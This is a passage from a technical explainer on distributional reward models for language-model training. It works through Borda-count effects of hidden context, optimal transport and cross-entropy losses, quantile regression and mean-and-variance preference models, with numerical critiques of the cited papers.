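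The percentage assigned to "slightly better" also affects the scores. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* uses 75% in its suggested guideline, 80% in its experiments, and 60% in the plain-language summary that accompanied it at the ICML 2025 conference. The corresponding gaps between the two responses' scores are 1.10, 1.39 and 0.41.

If the condition holds, grades and hard labels lead to the same best scores with unlimited data. Grades help when data is limited, because annotators who see no difference don't have to pick a winner, which would add noise. Liu and colleagues prove that grades never give a higher Rademacher complexity than hard labels. Rademacher complexity measures how easily a model can fit random noise, and a lower value gives a better guarantee on new data.

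They also trained two small reward models on four kinds of label and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs that differs from the training data.

| Label | Llama 3.2 1B accuracy | Gemma 2 2B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three grades | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Hard label | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Most of the gain comes from adding a "same" option. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, all the models scored between 93% and 94%, so the labels made little difference there.

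A larger reward model, rather than people, scored the responses in these pairs. Liu and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert each score gap into a share, then drew the labels from that share, so the labels satisfy the condition by construction. The experiment is good evidence that less noisy labels help a small reward model, but it can't show whether human grades are unbiased.

In a second experiment, the proportion of ties varied while the number of examples stayed fixed. When a quarter of the examples were ties, Gemma's RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 84.9% and Llama's barely changed. When every example was a tie, both models' accuracy fell below 50%, since a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same score.

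### The Borda count

Suppose a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' votes, and most of its customers have high incomes. They vote against responses that mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information is a small nuisance to the majority and very valuable to the minority, but each vote records only which response a customer prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to introduce hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model. Here the hidden context is income, but it could also be the day of the week or the instructions an annotator received.

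If everyone had the same utilities and their choices varied only as the Bradley-Terry formula describes, enough comparisons of each pair would recover those utilities, up to a constant. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that it is much less obvious what comparisons reveal when they come from a mixture of users. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in that case, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each response in the set, counting the comparison with itself as one half. Halpern and colleagues trace the connection to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, although he assumed that the votes followed the Bradley-Terry formula.

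Siththaranjan and colleagues' own example has three responses, and its population divides into three groups.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.57. B loses to A but beats C with 90%, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.60. B therefore ranks first by Borda count, even though A wins both of its contests and has by far the highest average utility.

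Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these vote shares gives scores of about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C. The model predicts that 54% of people prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A. With three or more responses, the model can therefore predict the wrong winner of a pair, however many votes the developer collects. A would have ranked above B without C, so the ranking also depends on which other responses the developer includes.

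The Borda count does not reflect how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it equals a response's average percentile across people's individual rankings. Someone who ranks a response last because they find it disastrous lowers its count no more than someone who ranks it last but finds it only slightly worse than the others.

It also gives annotators a reason to lie. In the example, A's supporters prefer B to C. If slightly more than a sixth of them claimed to prefer C, B's share against C would fall below 80% and A would come first.

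The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any response any score. Real preference data is far sparser, and often has only two responses per prompt. With two responses, the Borda count ranks the one with more votes higher. So the result is a better guide to the direction of the error than to the exact scores of a trained reward model.

Borda count and average utility agree under some conditions, mainly that people's deviations from the average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. This condition requires people to disagree equally widely about every response, which rules out the differences in spread that a distributional reward model is meant to predict.

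### The case for single scores

A developer may not need the distribution. Sun and colleagues argue that the purpose of a reward model is to identify the better response, so any scores that rank responses correctly are enough. This argument is convincing when the developer generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, where the sizes of the gaps between scores determine how far the policy moves.

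Single-score models also suit a small annotation budget. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard with 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, or more than 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, annotators typically compare each response only once. One vote per pair can be enough because the errors tend to cancel over thousands of similar pairs. With money for 40,000 judgements, a developer can cover 40,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs four times. The first option gives the reward model more kinds of prompt to train on but leaves no observed vote shares to check its predictions against.

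Average utility is not always the better goal, either. Computing it requires deciding how many mildly pleased users outweigh one who is badly harmed, while computing the Borda count does not. Li and colleagues made such a decision when they gave their worst category a reward of −3. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a system that gives full weight to extreme preferences could cater to the people who hold them, which they consider potentially quite dangerous.

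## Reward models that predict a share for each category

A categorical reward model predicts what share of people would put a response in each category. Li and colleagues built one for their six combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained it with optimal transport distance instead of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, because some wrong predictions are worse than others. Their argument is sound when the target shares are accurate, but weaker when only a few people judge each response.

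### From text to six shares

The model's backbone is a language model with 1.3 billion parameters that converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers. A small final layer, the distributional head, turns this list into one output per category. A single-score reward model works the same way, except that its head has only one output.

The outputs z₁ to z₆ could be any numbers, so they have to be converted into shares. Classifiers normally do this with the softmax function:

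share of category i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₆)).

Softmax converts the reward model's outputs into positive shares that add up to one. For example, outputs of 4, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 2 become 75.4%, 10.2%, 1.4%, 1.4%, 1.4% and 10.2%. With only two categories, softmax is the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

Training compares the predicted shares p with the target shares t. The cross-entropy loss is

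−(t₁ log p₁ + … + t₆ log p₆),

which extends the Bradley-Terry loss to more than two outcomes. Its minimum is at the target. Moving a small amount of probability from category j to category i changes the loss by that amount times (tⱼ/pⱼ − tᵢ/pᵢ), so no move helps once t/p is the same for every category. Since both sets of shares add up to one, that ratio must be 1.

Some papers use KL divergence instead, which is the sum of tᵢ log(tᵢ/pᵢ). This equals the cross-entropy minus a quantity that depends only on the target, so the two losses train the same model. Unlike cross-entropy, KL divergence is always zero for a perfect prediction.

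Li and colleagues use an example to argue against cross-entropy. In it, 90% of people find a response helpful and harmless and 10% find it neutral and harmless, so the target is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0). One prediction puts the 10% in the third category, "unhelpful, harmless", and another puts it in the sixth, "unhelpful, harmful". The second mistake is worse because it implies that a tenth of people consider the response harmful, when nobody does.

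Cross-entropy gives both predictions the same loss because it depends only on the shares predicted for categories that someone chose. Both losses are infinite if each prediction gives exactly zero probability to a category that 10% of people chose, but softmax never produces an exact zero. If each prediction gives that category 0.1%, both losses are 0.79, compared with 0.33 for a perfect prediction.

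The paper also states a more general lemma, that cross-entropy can't distinguish moving a little probability into one category from moving it into another, but this is true only if the two categories have equal target shares. If the target is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0, 0), a prediction that moves 0.1 from the first category to the second has a loss of 0.921, and one that moves it to the third has a loss of 0.938. Cross-entropy accounts for how many people chose each category but not for how similar the categories are.

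### Optimal transport

Optimal transport distance accounts for that similarity. A transport plan is a table T in which Tᵢⱼ is the amount of probability moved from category i of the prediction to category j of the target. No entry can be negative, each row must add up to a predicted share, and each column must add up to a target share. A cost matrix M assigns a weight to each move. Li and colleagues set Mᵢⱼ to |rᵢ − rⱼ|, the difference between the two categories' rewards. The loss is the smallest total of Tᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ that any transport plan can achieve.

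In the example, 90% of the probability is already in the right place. Moving the other 10% from the third category (reward −1) to the second (reward 0.5) gives a penalty of 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. Moving it from the sixth category (reward −3) gives 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35, so the penalty for the false alarm about harm is more than twice as large. The difference depends on the developer's rewards. With −5 for the worst category, the larger penalty would be 0.55.

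With these costs, the distance is the area between the predicted and target cumulative distributions, which give the share of judgements at or below each reward. It can be computed without searching for the lowest-cost plan. If the categories are placed on a line in order of reward, and 10% of the predicted probability but none of the target lies below a point between two of them, every plan must move at least 10% across that point. Moving probability in order, lowest rewards first, never moves more than necessary across any point.

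| Part of the reward scale | Length | Target share below | Share below if the 10% is in category 3 | Share below if the 10% is in category 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| −1.5 to −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| −1 to 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first prediction differs from the target by 0.1 over a length of 1.5, and the second by 0.1 over a length of 3.5, which again gives 0.15 and 0.35.

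Li and colleagues also prove that a response with a higher mean reward is closer to an ideal response, one that everyone finds helpful and harmless. This follows directly from how the distance is defined, because moving all the probability to a reward of 1 gives a distance of exactly 1 minus the mean reward. The theorem would hold for any spread of judgements, so it isn't a further argument for the distance and doesn't show that predicting the spread helps.

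### Two categories with the same reward

"Unhelpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" both have a reward of −1, so moving probability between them doesn't change the loss. If everyone finds a response helpful but harmful, and the model predicts that everyone will find it unhelpful but harmless, the loss is zero. Training therefore doesn't correct the split between these two categories. If the model assigns them 30% in total, the developer can't tell how much of that 30% represents people who find the response harmful. Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, because it treats the two as separate categories.

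The free move doesn't change the mean reward, and Li and colleagues use only the mean when they train a policy. But a developer who needs only the mean could predict it directly with ordinary regression.

The tie is easy to avoid by adding the separate scores that the paper also lists for the two questions. These include 1 for helpful and −3 for harmful, so "helpful, harmful" would get a reward of −2 instead of −1. A developer could also set separate costs for changes in helpfulness and changes in harmlessness. Optimal transport allows any such costs, although the shortcut with cumulative distributions would no longer work.

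### When few people judge each response

A harder problem arises when the target comes from a small sample. Suppose only one person judges each response. The target then has all its probability in one category, whose reward is y. All the predicted probability has to move to that category, so the loss is p₁|r₁ − y| + … + p₆|r₆ − y|.

In the earlier example, 80% of people find a response helpful and harmless and 20% find it unhelpful and harmful. If the model puts all its probability in one category, its average loss over many annotators is the average distance between that category's reward and the annotators' rewards.

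| Category given all the probability | Reward | Average transport loss |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | 1 | 0.8 |
| Neutral, harmless | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Unhelpful, harmless | −1 | 2.0 |
| Helpful, harmful | −1 | 2.0 |
| Neutral, harmful | −1.5 | 2.3 |
| Unhelpful, harmful | −3 | 3.2 |

When a prediction spreads its probability over several categories, its loss is the average of these numbers, weighted by the predicted shares. Predicting the true shares gives a loss of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 3.2 = 1.28, while predicting that everyone will find the response helpful and harmless gives 0.8. Training therefore favours the second prediction, which leaves out the critics.

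This happens for any set of true shares. A weighted average can't be lower than its lowest entry, so the best prediction always gives the full share to the category with the smallest average distance. This is the median category, where the running total of shares, counted from the lowest reward, reaches one half. The predicted mean reward is also wrong, at 1 instead of 0.2 in this example.

Cross-entropy recovers the true shares from the same data. If a share sᵢ of people choose category i, the average loss over single judgements is −(s₁ log p₁ + … + s₆ log p₆). This is the earlier formula with the true shares as the target, so the loss is lowest when the predicted shares equal the true ones (p = s). In the example, predicting the true shares gives a loss of 0.50, while predicting 99% in the first category and 1% in the last gives 0.93.

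Using more annotators reduces the problem with optimal transport. At each point on the reward scale, the loss is the absolute gap between the predicted and observed shares below that point, so predicting the median of the observed shares minimizes the average loss. The table shows the result when everyone else finds the response helpful and harmless, assuming independent annotators and many similar responses with the same true shares.

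| Annotators per response | Best prediction when 20% object | Best prediction when 10% object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 0% |
| 7 | 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 20% | 10% |
| 100 | 20% | 10% |

With three to five annotators, as in HelpSteer2, a model trained this way would predict that nobody objects to a response that 10% of people find harmful. Training on more responses wouldn't help, because the error comes from the loss. Li and colleagues' simulated targets are less affected, since each includes an estimate of the whole distribution. But a developer who collected human judgements on a typical budget would have this problem.

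One remedy is to square each gap between the cumulative shares before multiplying by the length. The two mistakes in Li and colleagues' example then have losses of 0.015 and 0.035, so the false alarm about harm is still penalized more. The average squared gap is smallest when the model predicts the mean of the observed shares, which equals the true share even if few people judge each response. Forecasters use this kind of loss for ordered outcomes and call it the ranked probability score. However, moving share between the two categories with a reward of −1 would still not change the loss.

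An optimal transport loss can also be slow to correct a confident mistake. Suppose that 20% of people choose the sixth category and the rest choose the first, but the model predicts 0.1% for the sixth and 99.9% for the first. With softmax, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the sixth output is the predicted share minus the target share, about −0.2. For optimal transport the slope is about −0.004, because changing the output barely changes such a small share. The model therefore gets a much weaker signal to raise its prediction for the sixth category.

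### The "Wasserstein" and "OT" versions

Li and colleagues train three versions of their reward model, using cross-entropy, "Wasserstein distance" and "optimal transport distance" as the loss, and report separate results for each. The difference between the last two is unclear. According to an appendix, Wasserstein distance is a special case of optimal transport in which the cost is a distance raised to a power p, and the p-th root is taken of the total. If p is 1 and the distance is the difference in rewards, the two losses are identical.

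The paper gives neither the power p nor the costs for its Wasserstein version. If p is 2, the two mistakes in the example give losses of 0.47 and 1.11. If p is 1 and the costs come from the categories' positions in the list instead of their rewards, the losses are 0.1 and 0.4. Another appendix describes adding a term that makes the calculation smoother, but doesn't connect it to either version. If one version does better, a reader can't tell which property of the loss was responsible.

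### A classifier for five ratings

Zhang and colleagues trained a similar model on human judgements. Their classifier, based on Llama 3 8B, predicts how annotators will divide between the ratings 1 to 5. It trains on the individual ratings in HelpSteer2 with KL divergence, so it learns the spread from several people's judgements of the same response. The small number of annotators per response makes the targets noisy but doesn't push the model towards the median. The loss ignores the order of the ratings. If everyone gives a response a 5 and the model puts 10% on another rating, the loss is the same whether that rating is 4 or 1.

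Zhang and colleagues compare the mean predicted ratings of two responses to decide which one people prefer. They measure disagreement about a response by multiplying the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s. This product is half the chance that two randomly chosen annotators would give opposite extreme ratings, and its maximum is 0.25, when people split evenly between 1 and 5. It works well for finding severe disputes but misses milder ones. If half of people rate a response 2 and half rate it 4, the product is zero, the same as if everyone rated it 3.

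The classifier predicts ratings for each response separately, so its predictions don't determine how many people prefer one response to another. Suppose that half the annotators are strict and rate response A 4 and response B 3, while the other half are generous and rate them 8 and 7. Everyone prefers A. But if we draw a rating for A and a rating for B independently, A wins only 75% of the time, because a quarter of the draws pair a strict rating of A with a generous rating of B.

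### Ratings learned from comparisons

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds that independence assumption into training. Its ordinal probabilistic reward model predicts shares for the ratings 1 to 9 but learns them mainly from comparisons. Fang and colleagues class both this model and Zhang and colleagues' classifier as categorical reward models, although the shares mean quite different things in the two models.

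Chen and colleagues prompt a language model to rate a response, take the probabilities it assigns to the digits 1 to 9, and divide each by their total. If those probabilities add up to 0.8 and the digit 7 has 0.4, the predicted share for 7 is 50%. The model needs no separate head because it already assigns a probability to every word or symbol that could come next.

During training, the model assigns ratings to the chosen and the rejected response. The predicted chance that the chosen response wins is the chance that its rating is higher when both are drawn independently:

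P(chosen wins) = sum over s of P(chosen gets s) × P(rejected gets less than s).

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Moving some of the chosen response's probability from rating k to k + 1 raises its chance of winning by the amount moved times the rejected response's share at k. This never increases the loss, so training on consistent labels pushes chosen responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1.

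Comparisons provide very little information about the spread of each response's scores. Suppose that annotators divide evenly between responses A and B, and a developer trains on every vote. The loss is smallest when the model predicts that each response has a 50% chance of winning and there are no ties. The model can achieve this by assigning B a score of 5 with certainty and splitting A evenly between 1 and 9. Swapping the two predictions gives the same loss, as does keeping B at 5 and splitting A evenly between 4 and 6. The votes show that people disagree about the pair, but not which response is divisive or how strongly people feel about it.

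Chen and colleagues trained on about 130,000 samples, mainly from two public datasets of chosen and rejected responses, so the spread of a predicted distribution is not fitted to several people's judgements of the same response. They interpret a wide distribution as a sign of low confidence and say that one with several peaks can capture disagreement among annotators, but this training data can't separate low confidence from disagreement. The approach does seem to improve ranking, since accuracy fell by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points across their benchmarks when they replaced their loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same language model.

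They then label each response good, normal or bad. For the general data, an AI system supplied most of the labels, with simple manual correction. A good response should get ratings from 7 to 9, a normal one from 4 to 6 and a bad one from 1 to 3. The first version of the training counts all ratings within the right range equally, which removes the push towards 9 and 1 when the two responses have different labels. The final version, called region flooding tuning, includes further combinations of ratings to restore that push.

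On 100 high-quality and 100 low-quality responses that experts picked, the new training moved most scores into the 7–9 and 1–3 ranges. This makes it much easier to set a minimum acceptable score, but the training could easily make predictions of disagreement worse. If 20% of people find a response harmful but its single label is "good", training moves probability away from the low ratings that would represent those people.

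Chen and colleagues also report much better calibration. They group the ratings into the three quality levels and measure expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The error was 26.7% for the original language model, 10.6% after training on comparisons and 5.2% with quality labels. A prediction counts as right if it matches the response's single label, which GPT-4o and human reviewers had verified. With a low error, about 80% of the responses that the model gives an 80% probability of being "good" have that label, but this doesn't mean that 80% of people would call each of them good.

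### Cut points of a score distribution

The reward model in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) predicts quantiles instead of a share for each category. A quantile is the score below which a given share of scores fall, so the shares are fixed and the model predicts the scores. For example, a tenth of scores fall below the 10% quantile, and half fall below the 50% quantile, which is the median.

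Quantile regression learns the cut point q for a share τ by minimizing an asymmetric loss. A score y above q adds τ × (y − q) to the loss, and a score below q adds (1 − τ) × (q − y). Raising q slightly reduces the loss at a rate of τ for each score above it and increases the loss at a rate of 1 − τ for each score below it. These changes cancel when the share of scores below q is τ. When τ is one half, the loss is half the absolute error, so minimizing it gives the median, as optimal transport did with one judgement per response. Other values of τ give the rest of the distribution, so quantile regression can recover the spread even from single judgements.

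In the example with 80% of judgements at 1 and 20% at −3, every quantile below 20% is −3 and every quantile above it is 1, so the jump at 20% shows the split. A developer can estimate what share of people would score a response below some threshold by finding the quantile at which the predictions cross that threshold.

Dorka fits 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A separate linear regression predicts each quantile from the features of a Llama 3 reward model with 8 billion parameters, which stays fixed during training. Because the regressions are separate, their predictions can be inconsistent, for example by placing the 10% quantile above the 15% one. A small network then assigns a weight to each attribute based on the prompt. Each final quantile is the weighted average of the attributes' quantiles at the same level.

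Averaging quantiles doesn't produce a mixture of the attribute distributions, though Dorka describes the result as one. Suppose a response always scores 0 on one attribute and 1 on another, and the two have equal weights. A mixture would have half its scores at 0 and half at 1, but the averaged quantiles are all 0.5, so the final distribution has no spread. If some people care mainly about the first attribute and others about the second, the final distribution doesn't show their disagreement.

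The training scores come from eight datasets, and Dorka leaves training on raw, conflicting annotations of the same response to future work. The predicted spread therefore reflects how much scores vary among responses with similar features, not how much several people disagree about one response. Some of that variation may come from annotators with different tastes, but some comes from what the features miss. For example, if the features don't capture whether code runs, the predicted correctness scores will be widely spread even if every annotator would agree.

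On RewardBench, Dorka's model scored 91.2%, and ArmoRM, a model with a similar design that predicts one number per attribute, scored 90.8%. He suspects that his model scored higher because it handles conflicting annotations better, but a 0.4-point difference is too small to support that explanation. RewardBench also has one correct answer per pair, so it can't show whether the predicted spread matches how people disagree.

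## Reward models that predict a mean and a variance

A mean-and-variance reward model assumes that people's scores for a response follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and predicts only its mean and variance. This makes it less flexible than a model that predicts category shares or quantiles, which can describe a distribution of almost any shape. A mean-and-variance model can learn from comparisons, the most common kind of preference data. But comparisons record only which response won, which isn't enough to determine how wide the curves are in absolute terms, so the developer has to get the scale from another source.

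### The normal model

Let μ be the mean of people's scores for a response and σ their standard deviation. If a person's scores for responses A and B are independent, the difference between them is also normal, with mean μA − μB and standard deviation √(σA² + σB²). The person prefers A when the difference is above zero, so

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

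Suppose A's mean is 1 higher than B's and both standard deviations are 1. The combined standard deviation is 1.41, and 76% of people prefer A. If both standard deviations were 2, only 64% would. A Bradley-Terry model can represent that drop only by moving the two scores closer together, while this model can represent it by increasing the standard deviations and leaving the means unchanged.

The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* in 1927. In the common form of his model, every curve has the same width. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a language model to predict a separate width for each response, using the negative logarithm of the probability above as the loss. They intend the width to represent hidden context, such as differences between annotators, rather than uncertainty from limited data, so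 it need not shrink to zero even with unlimited comparisons.

Wins and losses can reveal how widely opinions vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with artificial responses numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone values a response below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half of people value it at twice its number and the other half at zero. A response at 0.9 beats one at 0.1 half the time, and one at 0.7 half the time. These results fit a very wide distribution of scores but no single score, because a response that ties with 0.7 should easily beat 0.1. The trained model did predict wide distributions above 0.8.

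In that experiment, the model could learn how each response compared with many others. In most preference datasets, annotators compare a response with only one other, so the model has to infer the variance of that response's reward from comparisons involving similar responses.

### A measure of hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues also condense the predictions for a whole dataset into one number:

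r² = variance of the predicted means / (variance of the predicted means + average predicted variance).

If the predicted means have a variance of 4 across responses and the average predicted variance is 1, r² is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is the proportion of variation that is attributed to hidden context.

In the Anthropic dataset, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. A working measure should be lower on the combined data, because a model trained on it isn't told which criterion each annotator used.

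The level of r² is harder to interpret. A categorical model trained on the same data gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The order is the same, but hidden context would account for 11% of the variation in the helpfulness data under the mean-and-variance model and 37% under the categorical one. The measure also depends on which responses are in the dataset. Adding terrible responses would raise the variance of the means, and therefore r², even if people disagreed about the rest as much as before. r² seems reasonable for comparing similar datasets, but not for measuring how much a population disagrees.

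### Graded labels and cut points

The loss above uses only the winner of each comparison. Zhang and colleagues also use ties and the strength of each preference. In their model, an annotator calls a tie if the two scores differ by less than 0.5, a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and a significant preference if they differ by more. The score difference has a normal distribution, and the predicted share for each label is the area under its curve between that label's cutoffs.

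For example, if the mean gap is 1 and the combined standard deviation is 1.41, the cut point at 1.5 is 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, and 36% of a normal distribution lies above that point.

| Mean gap | Each σ | A significantly | A slightly | Tie | B slightly | B significantly | P(A preferred), no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36% | 28% | 22% | 11% | 4% | 76% |
| 1 | 2 | 43% | 14% | 13% | 11% | 19% | 64% |
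| 2 | 2 | 57% | 13% | 11% | 8% | 11% | 76% |

The widths double from the first row to the second, while the means stay the same. Significant preferences become more common in both directions, and the share of annotators who significantly prefer B rises from 4% to 19%. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the predicted shares and the annotators' actual shares.

Zhang and colleagues drop the assumption that a person's two scores are independent, because people tend to give similar responses similar scores. They add a correlation ρ, which changes the variance of the difference between the scores to σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB. For each pair, ρ is the share of annotators who called a tie, multiplied by 0, 0.5 or 1, whichever works best on development data. For example, if half the annotators call a tie, the multiplier is 1, and both standard deviations are 1, then ρ is 0.5 and the standard deviation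 of the difference falls from 1.41 to 1. Their published equation has a single ratio where the normal distribution needs a mean and a variance.

The correlation ρ can be used only in training, because it comes from annotations and a new pair has none. It also can't be negative, although real correlations can be. Suppose the people who like a long response dislike a short one, and those who like the short one dislike the long one. With a correlation of −1 and both standard deviations at 1, the difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of 2. A model that can't use a negative correlation has to raise each standard deviation to at least 1.41 to match this, which makes both responses look more divisive than they are.

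Some details of the training affect what the predicted widths mean. Zhang and colleagues found that training was more stable when they replaced Φ with the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. A standard logistic distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.81, compared with 1 for a standard normal. With a mean gap of 1 and both values of σ at 1, the five shares become 41%, 17%, 16%, 11% and 15%, which are closer to the second row of the table than to the first. Zhang and colleagues also add 0.1 to every σ, then add 0.05 to every predicted share and rescale, so every share stays between 4% and 84% in training. Converting the model's outputs into shares with the plain normal formula therefore gives different numbers from the ones fitted in training.

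### Why wins and losses can't fix the scale

Multiply every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number c. The formula for the chance that A wins becomes

Φ((cμA − cμB) / √(c²σA² + c²σB²)),

and c cancels. The first and third rows of the table show this for c = 2. People prefer A 76% of the time in both, so no number of votes can show which row is right. Adding a constant to every mean makes no difference either, which is also true of the Bradley-Terry model. That model has a fixed width, though, and the width supplies the unit.

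Fang and colleagues prove both results for constants that apply to the whole dataset. The problem is worse when annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, because each prompt can then have its own constants. A predicted σ of 2 for a poem and 1 for a recipe might mean that people disagree more about the poem, or only that σ is in different units for the two prompts. The network shares its parameters across prompts, which limits how much the unit can vary, but the votes don't force it to be the same for every prompt.

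A pair with a vote share of exactly 50% is the least informative, because it implies that the two means are equal, and the formula then gives 50% whatever the widths of the two distributions. Fang and colleagues discard these pairs, whether the annotators all called a tie or split evenly between the two responses.

Collecting more responses per prompt would help developers estimate the relative widths of the reward distributions. With k responses, the means and variances amount to 2k − 2 unknowns once the developer has chosen a unit and a zero point, and comparing every pair gives k(k − 1)/2 vote shares. Two responses give one share for two unknowns, and three responses give three shares for four unknowns. Four is the smallest number of responses that gives as many shares as unknowns, with six of each. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have two responses per prompt.

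### What the cut points settle

Graded labels do distinguish the first and third rows of the table, because 36% of people significantly prefer A in the first and 57% in the third. The mean and standard deviation double from the first row to the third, but the cut points stay at 0.5 and 1.5, so more of the distribution lies above them.

The scale can even be calculated from the shares. Let z₁ be the point below which a standard normal distribution has the same share as the people who prefer A at all, and z₂ the equivalent point for those who significantly prefer A. Then

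combined standard deviation = (1.5 − 0.5) / (z₁ − z₂),

mean gap = 0.5 + z₁ × combined standard deviation.

In the first row, 64% prefer A and 36% significantly prefer it, so z₁ is 0.35 and z₂ is −0.35. The formulas give a combined standard deviation of 1.41 and a gap of 1.

How meaningful this unit is depends on the labels. The HelpSteer2 labels come from differences between ratings, and the cut points lie halfway between whole numbers, so the unit is one rating point. In MultiPref, annotators decide what "slightly better" means. The model can't distinguish someone who calls every preference significant from someone with very strong opinions, and it attributes differences between annotators' labels to the responses.

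The zero point is still arbitrary, since all the labels are comparisons. The cut points determine only the combined standard deviation of a pair. A value of 1.41 could come from two responses with standard deviations of 1, or from one with 1.41 and another on which everyone agrees. If annotators also compared each of the two with a third response, the three combined variances would determine the three separate ones. With only two responses, the model again has to rely on what it learned from similar responses.

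### Two thresholds for each response

Fang and colleagues get the missing information from labels on single responses, which they call anchors. One label records whether a score reaches a lower threshold τ₁, and the other whether it reaches a higher threshold τ₂. Together they sort responses into bad, normal and good. If people's scores are normal, the shares who put a response above each threshold are

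q₁ = Φ((μ − τ₁) / σ) and q₂ = Φ((μ − τ₂) / σ).

Let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then μ − τ₁ = σz₁ and μ − τ₂ = σz₂. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes μ, which leaves

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

Suppose people rate a response from 1 to 5 and the thresholds are 2.5 and 4.5. If 80% give it at least a 3 and 30% give it a 5, then z₁ is 0.84 and z₂ is −0.52. The standard deviation is 2 / 1.37 = 1.46 and the mean is 2.5 + 1.46 × 0.84 = 3.73. The lower threshold alone wouldn't determine the mean and standard deviation, since 80% would also exceed it with a mean of 3.34 and a standard deviation of 1, or with a mean of 4.18 and a standard deviation of 2.

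These labels fix the scale, the zero point and each response's standard deviation. Doubling the mean and standard deviation in the example would raise the share above 4.5 from 30% to 84%, so the model can no longer rescale its predictions without a penalty.

The choice of thresholds greatly affects how accurately σ can be estimated. If they are very close together, the two shares are nearly equal and the second adds little information. If they are extreme, nearly everyone falls on the same side, and small errors in the shares become large errors in σ. In the example, if the share above the lower threshold were 99%, σ would be 0.70, and if it were 99.9%, σ would be 0.55. Fang and colleagues set the thresholds so that a quarter of responses score below the lower one and a quarter above the higher one.

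Developers rarely have enough judgements to apply the formulas to each response. Instead, the model predicts the probabilities of bad, normal and good (1 − q₁, q₁ − q₂ and q₂) and is trained with a cross-entropy loss against the anchors. In their main experiments, Fang and colleagues multiply this loss by 0.1 and add it to the loss on people's vote shares. Because the anchor loss is cross-entropy, one person's label per response can be enough.

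They also prove that, as the data grows, the estimated means and widths approach the true ones. The error shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(2α + d)), where n is the size of the smaller of the two datasets, d is the number of features that describe a response, and α measures how smoothly the true means and widths vary with those features. With α = 2 and ten features, halving the error takes 128 times as much data. Language models describe a text with thousands of features, for which the formula requires an impossible amount of data. The model that Fang and colleagues train may well learn faster, because its mean is just a weighted sum of features, which is much simpler than the flexible functions in the proof. But the theorem doesn't show how much faster, and it treats the features as fixed, although training changes them too.

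### Whose disagreement the variance measures

The proof assumes that the anchors and the votes come from the same distribution of scores, which would be true if the same population supplied both. In the experiments on four real datasets, however, a machine supplied all the anchors. People supplied the votes for three of the datasets, and simulated users supplied them for PersonalLLM.

One set of anchors came from a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, which gives each response a single score. Two more sets came from DeepSeek language models acting as judges. These judges graded each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities, and Fang and colleagues combined the grades into a weighted average. Instruction-following and factual correctness counted for 25% each, completeness for 20%, and clarity, conciseness and safety for 10% each. A response with a 1 for safety and a 10 for everything else would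 score 9.1, even if many people considered it dangerous.

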